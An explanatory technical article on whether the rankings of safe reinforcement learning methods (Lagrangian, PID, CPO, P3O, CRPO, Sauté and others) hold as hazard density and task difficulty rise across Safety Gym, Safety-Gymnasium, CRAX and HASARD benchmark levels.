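# How rankings of safe reinforcement learning methods change as hazards and task difficulty increase

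## Safe reinforcement learning, difficulty levels and how methods are ranked

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe events. The agent must then earn as much reward as it can while keeping the cost under a limit. Researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are standard sets of simulated tasks, and several benchmarks pose each task at two or three difficulty levels. Anyone who picks a method because it did well on the easy version assumes that it will also do well on the hard one, and researchers can test that assumption by comparing results across levels.

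### Reward, cost and the limit

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced the Safety Gym benchmark suite in 2019 in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In its Goal task, a robot has to reach a green goal zone on a floor scattered with circles that mark hazards. The simplest robot in the suite has one motor for turning and one for driving forwards and backwards. When the robot reaches the goal, the goal moves to a random new spot and everything else stays in place. An episode is one run of 1,000 steps, in which the robot has to reach as many goals as it can. The simulator shuffles the layout before each episode, so memorising a route doesn't help.

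Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt and extended the suite. The documentation page for this task, Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, gives the reward at each step as

reward = β × (previous distance to the goal − current distance to the goal)

where β is a constant, and adds a bonus for arriving. Driving towards the goal earns a little and driving away loses a little. The hazards appear nowhere in this formula. They are in effect paint on the floor: the robot can roll straight through them, and each step that it spends inside one adds 1 to the cost. The quickest route to the goal often crosses a hazard, and an agent that learns from reward alone will take it.

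Training produces a policy, which is a rule (in practice a neural network) that takes in the sensor readings and gives a probability for each possible action. Write π for the policy, and rₜ and cₜ for the reward and cost at step t. Ray and colleagues then state the problem like this:

maximise E[Σ rₜ] over all policies π, subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

The sums run over the steps of one episode, and E is the average over the episodes the policy would produce. The cost limit d is the highest average cost per episode at which a policy still counts as safe. Ray and colleagues set it at 25. Episodes last 1,000 steps and each step incurs at most one unit of cost, so the robot can incur the full cost on an average of 2.5% of steps and stay within the limit.

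The limit applies to an average over episodes, so a single episode can far exceed it. A policy that runs nine episodes without entering a hazard and then spends 250 steps of the tenth inside hazards averages 25 and passes. Stricter formulations limit the worst fraction of episodes or every single state, but the main benchmarks use the average.

Ray and colleagues object to subtracting the cost from the reward and training on the difference, because the designer would have to guess the size of the penalty. No formula turns "at most 25 unsafe steps" into the right penalty before training starts. If the penalty is too low, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too high, the agent may learn nothing. With a constraint, the designer sets the limit and the algorithm balances reward against cost.

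Comparisons also include an unconstrained baseline, an ordinary learner that ignores cost. This is usually PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps). Its reward shows roughly how much is available to an agent that does not have to be safe, and its cost shows whether the limit is binding. If PPO exceeds the limit, an agent has to give up some reward to stay within it. If PPO stays under the limit anyway, the task mainly tests how well methods maximise reward, and the results are little evidence of how well they handle safety.

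### What a difficulty level changes

Ray and colleagues define Safety Gym's three levels by the density of unsafe elements. Level 0 has none and is meant for debugging, level 1 has some, and level 2 is very dense with them. Combining three robots with three tasks gives nine constrained environments at each of levels 1 and 2, or eighteen in total.

Safety-Gymnasium defines difficulty by hazard density, the number of unsafe objects or zones for the size of the environment, but moving from level 1 to level 2 of its Goal task also changes the kind of hazard and the length of the trip. According to the code in its *Task Example*, level 1 has eight circular hazards and one vase, a small fragile block that the robot may hit without incurring a cost, on a floor of 3 by 3 units. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases on a floor of 4 by 4, and the vases now carry a cost. The density of the circular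 hazards falls from 0.89 to 0.63 per square unit, while the density of everything that carries a cost, vases included, rises from 0.89 to 1.25. All of that increase comes from vases, which are solid and move when the robot bumps them. The goals are also roughly a third further apart because the floor is wider.

(The same goes for Push, in which the robot shoves a box to the goal. Safety-Gymnasium lists two hazards and one pillar at level 1, where the pillar is free to hit, and four of each at level 2.)

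Two later benchmarks go further from pure density. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, offer eight tasks that run quickly on graphics processors, each with levels 1 to 3, and for most of them they change one main setting from level to level. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, built six tasks on the engine of the video game Doom, where the agent sees only a first-person picture. They raise the difficulty by changing settings and also by adding new mechanics. A selection:

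| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | What gets harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (CRAX): a jointed arm touches a target | 4 hazards | 7 hazards | 10 hazards | More hazards |
| Velocity (CRAX): a robot runs forward under a speed limit | 1.0 × the unconstrained agent's speed | 0.75 × | 0.5 × | Stricter rule |
| Lift (CRAX): a six-legged spider walks with some feet off the floor | 2 feet | 3 feet | 4 feet | Stricter rule, and harder walking |
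| Push (CRAX): a robot pushes a block to a goal | Goal stands still | Goal moves at 0.3 | Goal moves at 0.6 | Harder task |
| Remedy Rush (HASARD): collect health items, avoid harmful ones | 40 harmful items, 30 health vials | 60 and 20, with spells of darkness | 80 and 10, with longer darkness | More hazards and harder task |
| Armament Burden (HASARD): carry weapons to a delivery zone without overloading | Open map | Obstacles and rough terrain | Adds decoys and acid pits | More hazards and harder task |

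The last column separates three meanings of "harder". With more hazards, the agent incurs a safety cost in more of the environment. A stricter rule leaves the environment unchanged but allows the agent to do less in it. A harder task makes the reward harder to earn, even for an agent with no safety limit.

Reach is one of the clearest examples in these benchmarks of a task made harder by adding hazards. Velocity is an equally clear example of a task made harder by a stricter rule. It has no obstacles at any level, and the humanoid robot's speed limit drops from 1.41 metres per second to 1.06 and then 0.71. In CRAX's Push, the goal starts to move, so the robot has to aim at where the goal will be.

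Other cases are mixed. At level 3 of Lift, the spider may stand only on its two middle feet, which is a stricter rule but also requires a different skill from walking on four legs. Remedy Rush doubles the harmful items, cuts the vials to a third, and turns the lights off at intervals. Armament Burden is the extreme case. Its level 3 adds decoys, which weigh the agent down and earn nothing on delivery, so the agent has to work out which of the items it carried produced the reward. It also adds twenty acid pits, which the agent could jump over if it carried less. If the order of methods changes between levels 1 and 3 of that task, no one can tell from the scores alone which of these changes caused it.

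Mathematically, adding hazards that the robot can roll through is similar to imposing a stricter rule, such as a lower speed limit, because both change only the cost function. But they require the agent to learn different things. It can take a detour around a hazard zone, while a speed limit applies wherever it drives. Solid hazards differ from both because they also obstruct an agent that ignores cost.

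The reward of PPO, the unconstrained baseline, gives a rough test of whether a higher level makes the task itself harder. PPO ignores cost, so its reward should fall if the task gets harder but stay the same if the level only adds pass-through hazards or tightens a rule. On Reach, its reward stays flat across the three levels (206, 204 and 206). The test is only rough because PPO's reward on Velocity falls by more than half between levels 2 and 3, even though only the speed limit, which PPO ignores, is supposed to change. That fall presumably comes from the training runs rather than the level.

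Safety Gym and CRAX both keep the cost limit at 25 at every difficulty level, even though the opportunities for harm increase. In CRAX, a Reach episode lasts 200 steps and a Velocity episode lasts 2,000, so the same limit permits ten times as much cost per step on Reach. Benchmarks also measure cost differently. Safety Gym counts unsafe steps, CRAX's Goal task assigns a higher cost the deeper the robot moves into a hazard, and some HASARD tasks count lost health or harmed bystanders.

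Raw rewards are also hard to compare across levels. HASARD's Detonator's Dilemma rewards the agent for blowing up barrels, and its hardest level, level 3, has twenty barrels while its easiest has ten, so a method could earn more at level 3 and still be doing worse. The usual remedy is to divide a safe method's reward by the unconstrained baseline's reward on the same task and level. This ratio is called the retained reward here. If PPO earns 25 and the safe method earns 15, the retained reward is 0.6. Ji and colleagues report their results in this form, and Ray and colleagues normalise by PPO in much the same way. Normalising doesn't change the order of methods within one task and level, because every reward is divided by the same positive number, but it matters when averaging over tasks or comparing levels.

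### From scores to an order

Each method gets a reward and a cost on every task, so ranking the methods requires a rule for combining the two. Ray and colleagues first rank every agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that keeps to it, regardless of reward. Among agents that keep to the limit and have trained for equally long, one dominates another if it is better on reward or cost rate and no worse on the other. The cost rate is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps, so it includes costs incurred while the agent was still learning. With a limit of 25 per episode and episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode had a cost equal to the limit.

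This rule does not always produce a full ranking. If one robot earns 20 at a cost rate of 0.020 and another earns 15 at a cost rate of 0.015, neither dominates. Someone who wants to rank them has to decide how much safer training is worth.

The later benchmarks avoid this problem by looking mainly at the finished policy. HASARD's main results mark as best the method with the highest reward within the cost limit, or the one with the lowest cost if no method stays within it. CRAX counts how many of its eight tasks a method wins by this standard, and separately reports the share of tasks on which it is safe. A method that crashes often during training but ends with a safe policy is therefore penalized under Safety Gym's rule but not in CRAX's summary table. As a result, the same training runs can put two methods in opposite orders under the two approaches.

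Under all of these rules, a tiny difference in cost near the limit can decide whether a policy counts as safe. A policy with an average cost of 24.9 is safe and one with 25.1 is not, even though the two robots' behaviour would look the same. Many safe methods deliberately steer the cost towards the limit, because staying well below it often means giving up reward, so their results tend to fall just above or just below it. Ray and colleagues allow for this by accepting violations "within noise of zero" when they compare whole algorithms, but CRAX's count of wins has no such tolerance. Some of the changes in ranking between difficulty levels will come from these small differences in cost, and they deserve less weight than a change in which one method's reward collapses.

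Results also depend on the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the layouts the agent meets. Two training runs of the same method that differ only in seed can produce very different results, so papers average over several seeds: three in Safety Gym, five in HASARD's main results and ten in CRAX's.

Once there is an order at each level, the remaining job is to say how similar two orders are. The standard tool is a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1, and the one that is easiest to work out by hand is Kendall's tau. Take every pair of methods. If the same member of the pair is ahead at both levels, the pair agrees. If the lead changes hands, it disagrees. Then

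tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and an even split gives 0.

Suppose four methods rank A, B, C, D at the easy level and B, A, D, C at the hard level. Of the six pairs of methods, two switch order (A and B, and C and D) and four keep the same order, so Kendall's tau is (4 − 2) / 6, or about 0.33.

Tau gives no special weight to first place. Suppose the easy level ranks four methods A, B, C, D. If the hard level ranks them B, A, C, D, only one pair has flipped and tau is still fairly high at 0.67, but the winner has changed. If the hard level ranks them A, D, C, B, three pairs have flipped and tau is 0, yet A still wins. The winner matters to someone who only wants to know which method to use, while tau matters to someone who wants to know whether easy levels are informative in general. Claims that "the ranking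 holds" or "the ranking changes" can confuse the two.

Tau can also be high by chance when few methods are compared. Four methods can finish in 24 different orders, and four of those have a tau of 0.67 or more with any given order. If the order on the hard level were random, one comparison in six would still seem to show fairly strong agreement. Seven methods make 21 pairs, which is better but still not many.

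### The question and three answers to it

Do the methods that do best at an easy level still do best at a hard one?

One view is that methods keep the same ranking as tasks get harder. Safety Gym's design relies on a similar assumption. Ray and colleagues recommend a gradient of difficulty so that practitioners can iterate quickly on the simplest tasks before moving to the hardest, which helps only if lessons from the simple tasks carry over.

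A second view is that the ranking changes because different conditions favour different methods. The finding in CRAX that no method dominates across tasks is consistent with this view.

The third view is that current experiments cannot settle the question. Its supporters can point to an appendix of the same CRAX paper, where Tomilin and colleagues found that three seeds were too few to determine the order of the methods even at level 1.

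## How each method enforces the cost limit

Most safe reinforcement learning methods share a base learner, the algorithm that maximises reward, and differ mainly in what they add to keep the cost under the limit. If dense hazards or a harder task weaken some of these additions more than others, the ranking should change. But a weakness inferred from an update rule is only a prediction, and benchmark results may contradict it.

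The base learner is usually PPO, but sometimes its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimisation). Both collect a batch of episodes with the current policy, estimate which changes to it would raise the reward, and make a small update. TRPO looks for the best policy within a set distance of the current one. PPO achieves a similar effect with less computation by removing the incentive to shift an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in one update.

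Here θ is the weights of the policy network, R(θ) is the policy's average reward per episode, C(θ) is its average cost, and d is the cost limit. The gradient ∇R points in the direction of weight change that raises the reward fastest, and ∇C points in the direction that raises the cost fastest. Without a safety limit, a learner repeats the update θ ← θ + η∇R(θ), where η is a small step size. The notation [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

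Most of the methods weigh cost against reward, explicitly or implicitly, and the right weight depends on the task and level. It is the slope, at the cost limit, of the trade-off curve, which gives the best reward achievable at each limit. If raising the limit from 25 to 26 would let the best safe robot earn 0.3 more reward, the right weight is about 0.3, because an agent that maximises reward minus 0.3 × cost will end up near the limit. This weight probably changes with difficulty. When there are more hazards and the limit stays at 25, one more permitted unsafe step should save a longer detour, so the right weight should rise. When the task itself gets harder and reward becomes scarce, an unsafe step gains less reward, so the right weight should fall.

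### A fixed penalty: PPOCost

PPOCost uses the simplest rule:

θ ← θ + η(∇R(θ) − w∇C(θ))

This method amounts to training PPO on the reward minus a fixed weight w times the cost. The limit d doesn't appear in the rule. Tomilin and colleagues set w to 1 on every CRAX task, so the penalty is heavy where the reward per episode is 30 but trivial where it is 5,000.

The range of workable penalty weights can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a region smaller than the circle's radius. The robot maximised its reward at very high cost when the penalty weight was 1, and kept the cost down but never learned to earn any reward when the weight was 5.

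PPOCost should therefore exceed the cost limit as hazards increase, because the right weight rises and a w that suited level 1 is too low at level 3. If the task gets harder instead, the right weight falls, so the same w is too high and the agent should become overcautious.

### An adaptive multiplier: PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian

Lagrangian methods adjust the weight during training. Ray and colleagues state the problem for both of these methods as

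max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0, of R(θ) − λ(C(θ) − d)

where λ is the multiplier. The policy update pushes this expression up and the multiplier update pushes it down. When the cost is over the limit, the bracket is positive and a larger λ lowers the expression, so λ rises. When the cost is under the limit, λ falls. In symbols:

θ ← θ + η(∇R(θ) − λ∇C(θ))

λ ← [λ + K(C(θ) − d)]₊

The constant K sets how fast the multiplier moves. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian share the multiplier rule and differ only in the base learner, so more hazards should affect both similarly. If the gap between them widened with difficulty, that would suggest the base learner was the cause.

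Lagrangian methods can be slow to enforce the cost limit. The multiplier λ usually starts at zero, so the agent ignores cost at first, and λ has to rise before the penalty matters. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the convergence proofs assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Training can pass through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns about this and advises against confusing such methods with a hard safety filter, which blocks unsafe actions.

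Starting with a high multiplier does not solve this. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 on their simplest robot, the cost stayed within the limit, but the reward could fall substantially. The multiplier can also adjust too slowly later in training. In the four-legged robot's circle task, their Lagrangian learner stayed roughly within the limit until about update 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose sharply.

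That episode suggests that on a harder task, where a skill takes longer to learn, the spike in cost would come later and leave less of the training run for the multiplier to adjust. A multiplier that climbed high during a long unsafe phase may instead suppress the exploration that the agent needs to learn the skill.

With more hazards, an untrained agent starts further over the limit, so each update adds more to λ, and λ should overshoot by more when the cost comes down. According to *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), a strong correction overshoots where a small change in the policy changes the cost a lot, and a weak correction takes too long where the cost barely responds. The plain multiplier does not adjust for this difference. In a crowded arena, a slightly different route can mean several more hazards, so small policy changes presumably have large effects on cost more often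 there, which is another reason to expect more overshoot.

The size of the reward also affects how quickly the multiplier adapts. Stooke and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the right value of λ by ten, while K stays the same. When they did this on Safety Gym's easiest Goal task, training went as if they had divided the multiplier's settings by ten. The same multiplier can therefore become effectively slower if the next level has larger rewards, or faster if it has smaller ones, even if the hazards don't change.

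### A damped multiplier: PPOPID

Stooke and colleagues treat the multiplier as a control problem, like holding a room at a set temperature. The plain multiplier is what engineers call an integral controller, because it adds up past errors. PPOPID adds two more terms, one proportional to the current error and one to the latest change in cost, which makes it a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). At each update it computes

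e = C(θ) − d

S ← [S + e]₊

D = [C(θ) − previous C(θ)]₊

λ = [K_P·e + K_I·S + K_D·D]₊

Here e is the current excess over the limit, S is the running total of past excesses, and D is the latest rise in cost. D is zero when the cost falls, so the derivative term resists increases without slowing decreases. When K_P and K_D are zero, the rule reduces to the plain multiplier.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the measured episode costs at four successive updates are 60, 40, 20 and 15. The plain multiplier starts at 0 with K = 0.1. The PID multiplier uses the same integral gain, K_I = 0.1, with K_P = 0.2 and K_D = 0.05. Stooke and colleagues initialise the previous cost at zero, so the first measurement counts as a rise of 60.

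| Update | Cost | Excess e | Running total S | Plain multiplier | PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35 | 35 | 3.5 | 7.0 + 3.5 + 3.0 = 13.5 |
| 2 | 40 | 15 | 50 | 5.0 | 3.0 + 5.0 + 0 = 8.0 |
| 3 | 20 | −5 | 45 | 4.5 | −1.0 + 4.5 + 0 = 3.5 |
| 4 | 15 | −10 | 35 | 3.5 | −2.0 + 3.5 + 0 = 1.5 |

The plain multiplier λ is 3.5 both when the cost is 60 and when it is 15. It keeps rising while the cost is over the limit of 25, even if the cost is falling quickly, so it peaks just before the cost drops below the limit. It then falls only as fast as new shortfalls cancel the old excesses. Meanwhile, the agent gives up reward to reduce a cost that is already low enough, which is the overshoot into excess caution. Eventually λ gets so low that the cost climbs back over the limit, and the cycle can repeat.

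The PID multiplier starts much higher and comes down much sooner. If the cost stayed at 15, it would reach zero after two more updates, against four for the plain one. Stooke and colleagues also divide the policy update by 1 + λ to keep its size steady, so the cost gradient gets λ/(1 + λ) of the total weight. At the fourth update that is 78% with the plain multiplier and 60% with the PID one. (In real training the costs would respond to the multiplier, so the two runs would soon diverge. The table only shows how each rule reacts to the same measurements.)

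A larger K also makes the plain multiplier respond faster, but it can lower the reward. On a Safety Gym task in which a four-legged robot presses buttons, Stooke and colleagues found that a fast plain multiplier removed the oscillations in cost, but the multiplier itself swung between extremes and the reward fell. Adding the proportional term to a slower multiplier damped most of the oscillation and kept the reward high. Across four tasks with three different robots, the proportional term also reduced the total violation during training, except at the fastest settings of the integral gain.

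PPOPID should therefore enforce the cost limit better than PPO-Lagrangian when more hazards make the early costs larger. Its likely weakness is that it depends on three gains instead of one. Gains that damp the cost at level 1 may correct it too weakly or too erratically at level 3, where the cost is larger and noisier.

The balance between the gains also affects how close the cost settles to the limit. A purely proportional controller needs a lasting excess to keep the multiplier above zero. If K_P = 0.2 and the correct multiplier is 2, the cost has to stay 10 above the limit. The integral term is meant to remove that gap. CRAX sets the proportional gain to 10 and the integral and derivative gains to 0.01 each, and it caps the integral. If harder levels need a larger multiplier, PPOPID's cost could settle slightly above 25 and count as unsafe.

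### A penalty only above the limit: P3O

P3O, short for penalised proximal policy optimisation, charges the agent only for the part of the cost that exceeds the limit. Leaving out PPO's clipping, the rule that Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose is to choose the new weights that maximise

R̂(θ) − κ[Ĉ(θ) − d]₊

The hats mark estimates from the latest batch of episodes. When the estimated cost is under the limit, the penalty is zero and P3O behaves like ordinary PPO. Above the limit, each extra unit of cost lowers the objective by κ.

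This makes P3O less sensitive than PPOCost to the size of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that any κ at least as large as the right multiplier gives the same best policy as the original problem with its limit. In theory, an oversized κ does not push the cost far below the limit, because there is nothing to gain from going lower. In practice, P3O uses data from the old policy, and Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error this introduces grows in proportion to κ. So κ should ideally be only slightly larger than the right multiplier, which is not known in advance.

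Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed κ worked well across their tasks once they normalised the estimates in the objective. Tomilin and colleagues instead start κ at 0.01, multiply it by 1.1 to raise it or by 0.9 to lower it, and cap it at 50. Reaching 1 from the starting value takes 49 increases in a row.

If hazards raise the right penalty weight, κ starts further below it and takes longer to reach it, so P3O should commit more violations early in training. By the end of training, its cost should be close to the limit, because P3O imposes no penalty while the cost is acceptable. P3O could then keep more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on dense levels but still fail the safety test on some of them by a unit or two. For the same reason, a harder task should hurt P3O less than it hurts methods that are slow to relax a penalty.

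### A constrained step: CPO and FOCOPS

CPO (constrained policy optimisation) builds the limit into each step instead of into the objective. It extends TRPO. Write Δ for the change in the network's weights, g for the reward gradient and b for the cost gradient. Achiam and colleagues choose Δ to

maximise gᵀΔ

subject to C(θ) − d + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

The expression gᵀΔ is a linear estimate of the gain in reward. The first condition keeps a similar estimate of the cost within the limit. The second keeps the new policy close to the old one, with H measuring how strongly each change in the weights alters the agent's behaviour. Solving this problem also yields a multiplier, but CPO recalculates it at every update, so excess cost from earlier updates does not carry over. If no step within the permitted distance satisfies the cost condition, CPO takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing the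 cost. In either case, it then shortens the step if necessary until estimates from the batch satisfy the conditions.

Everything depends on the forecasts. Achiam and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on the cost after an exact version of the step:

C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later costs count for less (the bound applies to discounted cost). The quantity ε measures how much the new policy's choices can raise the expected cost in the worst single situation. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound allows an excess of about 1,400 times ε. A limit of 25 means little against a margin like that unless ε is tiny, so CPO's safety in practice depends on the forecasts being much better than the worst case.

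With more hazards, CPO should exceed the cost limit more often or spend many of its updates on recovery steps that don't improve reward. In a crowded arena, one wrong turn can lead to a long run of unsafe steps, which raises ε. The cost may also curve sharply as the route changes, so a linear approximation holds over a shorter distance. Solid objects may be worse than zones marked on the floor, since a collision can change the robot's whole path. Making the task harder without changing the cost should harm CPO's safety less.

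In the original experiments, on simple circle and gathering tasks, CPO kept the cost close to the limit. To add a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues mostly had CPO constrain the cost plus a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. Ray and colleagues left out that estimate when they tested CPO on Safety Gym, where it broke the limit almost everywhere. The estimate's absence may explain part of that failure, although Achiam and colleagues found CPO nearly safe without it on their own tasks.

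FOCOPS starts from the same constrained step and avoids most of the heavy computation. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), which introduced it, splits the update into two parts. FOCOPS first works out the best safe update as if it could set the probability of every action directly, without a network:

π*(a|s) ∝ πₖ(a|s) · exp[(A_R(s,a) − λA_C(s,a))/τ]

Here πₖ is the current policy, and A_R and A_C are estimates of how much more reward and cost an action a brings in situation s than the policy's average choice. The constant τ controls how far the target moves from the current policy. The target makes actions with good reward and little cost more likely and high-cost actions less likely. FOCOPS then trains the network to match this target, using samples from the current policy and ordinary gradients.

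The weight λ again acts as a multiplier. In CRAX it has its own learning rate and an upper limit of 100, so FOCOPS may have some of the same delay as PPO-Lagrangian. *CUP* (2022), a paper on a related method, restates the derivation of this target with the condition that the current policy already satisfies the constraint. On a level with dense hazards, the policy usually violates the constraint at the start of training.

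A harder task seems likely to hurt FOCOPS more than additional hazards would. The exponential magnifies errors in the advantage estimates. With τ = 1, overestimating an action's advantage by 1 multiplies its weight in the target by 2.7. Estimates tend to be poor when reward is rare or when a robot has to coordinate many joints. The target also only reweights actions that the current policy already takes with some probability, which may slow down learning a new way of moving. PPO works locally as well, so this may not separate the two methods. If the agent can already do the task, more hazards should mainly change λ, which FOCOPS may handle well.

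### Alternating steps: CRPO

CRPO dispenses with the multiplier and switches between two kinds of update:

if C(θ) ≤ d, then θ ← θ + η∇R(θ)

otherwise θ ← θ − η∇C(θ)

When the measured cost is within the limit, CRPO takes a step that only improves the reward. When the cost is over the limit, it takes a step that only reduces the cost. With the costs from the worked example, it would take two cost steps at 60 and 40, then two reward steps at 20 and 15. Because CRPO has no stored penalty, it returns to improving the reward as soon as the cost is within the limit. *CRPO* (2020) counts cost steps separately in its convergence proof, and their share of all steps indicates where the method might struggle.

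Suppose that near the limit, each of CRPO's reward steps raises the cost by 2 and each cost step lowers it by 2. The policy's cost then hovers around 25, and half the updates improve the reward. In a denser arena, where the shortest routes run through more hazards, a reward step might raise the cost by 6 while a cost step still lowers it by 2. Three in four updates must then reduce the cost, and some of them will undo what the agent has just learned about the task. CRPO's reward should therefore fall as hazards increase. A harder task should also slow CRPO down, because difficult movements take many reward steps to learn and the cost steps interrupt that learning.

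CRPO should also finish close to the limit, either above or below it depending on the last few updates. Tomilin and colleagues set its switching tolerance to zero, so when the cost is near the limit, a noisy estimate can trigger the wrong kind of step. If any cost above 25 counts as a failure, CRPO could look less safe on hard levels than it actually is.

### A budget in the state: Sauté

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, change the environment and leave the learning algorithm alone. They give the agent an extra input z, the safety budget it has left, which starts at the limit and shrinks with each unsafe event:

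z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ

They then replace the reward once the budget has run out:

reward at step t = rₜ if zₜ ≥ 0, and −n if zₜ < 0

If γ were 1, z would be the limit minus the cost so far. Dividing by a γ slightly below 1 keeps the budget consistent with discounted costs. Any base learner can train in the modified environment, and CRAX's PPOSauté uses PPO. Because the agent observes z, it can take a shortcut through a hazard early in an episode and drive more carefully when the budget is nearly gone. Most of the other methods don't give the policy this information. Sootla and colleagues also show that a policy trained with one budget can work with others.

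Sauté is designed to keep the cost of every episode within the limit, whereas the benchmarks only require the average cost to be within it. If costs vary between episodes, keeping the highest under 25 requires an even lower average, and denser random layouts probably increase that variation. As hazards multiply, a Sauté agent that enforced its constraint would therefore give up more reward than it needs to in order to meet the benchmarks' limit.

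Early training could be a bigger problem. With γ = 1 for simplicity, an inexperienced agent that spends 10% of its steps in hazards uses up a budget of 25 after 250 steps, then receives a reward of −n on each of the episode's other 750 steps, whatever it does. If denser hazards raise that share to 20%, the budget lasts 125 steps and the reward is fixed for the remaining 875. The agent learns nothing about the task or safety from those steps, because neither making progress nor entering another hazard changes the reward. A harder task would make this worse, since the agent would need more experience of earning reward and get less.

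The penalty n creates a second risk. The exact method needs an infinite penalty, but Sootla and colleagues use a finite n because learning algorithms cannot handle infinities. If n is small, the agent may learn to earn reward quickly and take the penalty later. Discounting makes this more likely, because with γ = 0.99 an event 300 steps away counts for about 5% of what it would if it happened now. Discounting also means that late unsafe steps use up little of the budget, although the benchmark counts them in full. Sauté might therefore behave much like unconstrained PPO if n is small and learn almost nothing if n is large. More hazards should narrow the range of n between these extremes.

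### Expected weaknesses

These are the predictions to compare with the benchmark results:

| Method | Mechanism | Expected weakness |
|---|---|---|
| PPOCost | Subtracts a fixed multiple of cost from reward | Breaks the limit as hazards multiply, and gets overcautious as the task gets harder |
| PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian | Multiplier rises while cost exceeds the limit and falls afterwards | Larger early costs drive the multiplier too high and reward collapses |
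| PPOPID | Multiplier also responds to the current excess and to rises in cost | Gains that suit one level may not suit another, and cost may settle just over the limit |
| P3O | Penalises only the cost above the limit | Penalty starts too low on dense levels, and final cost may be slightly too high |
| CPO | Chooses each step using local forecasts of reward and cost | Forecasts get worse among dense or solid hazards, so it breaks the limit |
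| FOCOPS | Computes a safe target policy and trains the network to imitate it | Poor reward estimates on hard tasks distort the target |
| CRPO | Takes reward steps under the limit and cost steps over it | Cost steps crowd out reward steps, and final cost hovers around the limit |
| Sauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget and replaces reward once it is spent | Budget runs out early among dense hazards, leaving little to learn from |

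## The view that the order of methods holds

On this view, extra hazards lower every method's reward but don't change the order of the methods, because the difficulty levels of a task have so much in common. When Safety Gym's Goal task moves from level 1 to level 2, the robot, its sensors, the reward formula and the learning code all stay the same. A method that can't learn to steer past a few hazards is unlikely to learn to steer past many, and a Lagrange multiplier that fluctuates widely at level 1 will probably do so at level 2 as well.

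Benchmark designers already rely on rankings holding across difficulty levels. Ray and colleagues recommend six of the eighteen constrained Safety Gym environments for researchers who lack the computing power to train every method on all of them, and five of the six are level 1. Ji and colleagues list only level 1 versions of the navigation tasks in their main single-agent results table and put the level 2 scores in an appendix. Similarly, Tomilin and colleagues designed the lowest level of CRAX for comparing existing methods and the highest to leave room for future ones.

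### Safety Gym's two levels

The oldest evidence is from 2019, when Ray and colleagues trained three safe methods and two unconstrained ones on the eighteen environments. The two simpler robots trained for 10 million steps and the four-legged one for 100 million. The researchers tuned the settings of each type of algorithm by hand. The scores below are averages over the nine environments at each level.

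| Method | Retained reward, level 1 | Retained reward, level 2 | Excess cost, level 1 (PPO = 1) | Excess cost, level 2 (PPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.509 | 0.153 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.354 | 0.126 | 0.034 | 0.019 |
| CPO | 0.946 | 0.621 | 0.757 | 0.428 |

The methods rank in the same order at both levels. TRPO-Lagrangian comes first and PPO-Lagrangian second, both with an excess cost close to zero. CPO comes last because it breaks the limit by a wide margin, though it earns the most reward. Ranking by reward alone gives a different order (CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian), which is also the same at both levels. The same order appears in the recommended set of six environments and the full set of eighteen.

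CPO's excess over the cost limit is measured relative to PPO's, so it seems to improve at level 2 only because PPO's costs jump when there are more hazards. If PPO exceeded the limit by 30 at level 1 and by 150 at level 2, CPO's excess would rise from about 23 to about 64.

TRPO-Lagrangian's lead in reward over PPO-Lagrangian shrinks from 0.155 at level 1 to 0.027 at level 2. The relative lead shrinks less, from 44% to 21%. TRPO-Lagrangian's reward still falls by a larger share (70% against 64%), so the two methods might have tied or switched places at a third, harder level. A lead of 0.027 is also very small for a comparison based on three seeds.

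Neither Lagrangian method beats the other at either level under Safety Gym's rule for comparing safe methods, because TRPO-Lagrangian's costs during training were slightly higher both times. The results still show a clear gap between the Lagrangian methods and CPO, and a small lead for one Lagrangian method over the other. Three methods can be ranked in only six ways, so two random rankings would match one time in six. The averages also include the four-legged robot, on which both Lagrangian methods earned almost no reward.

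### The reversal of CPO and the Lagrangian methods

The same paper contains evidence against a stable order. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO kept to the limit better than a Lagrangian method. The order was reversed in Safety Gym, where CPO broke the limit in virtually every environment and the Lagrangian methods more or less kept to it. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in CPO and infer that their environments are harder than those used in earlier tests of CPO. If they are right, difficulty did change the order, but the change occurred somewhere below Safety Gym's level 1, so comparing levels 1 and 2 would not show it.

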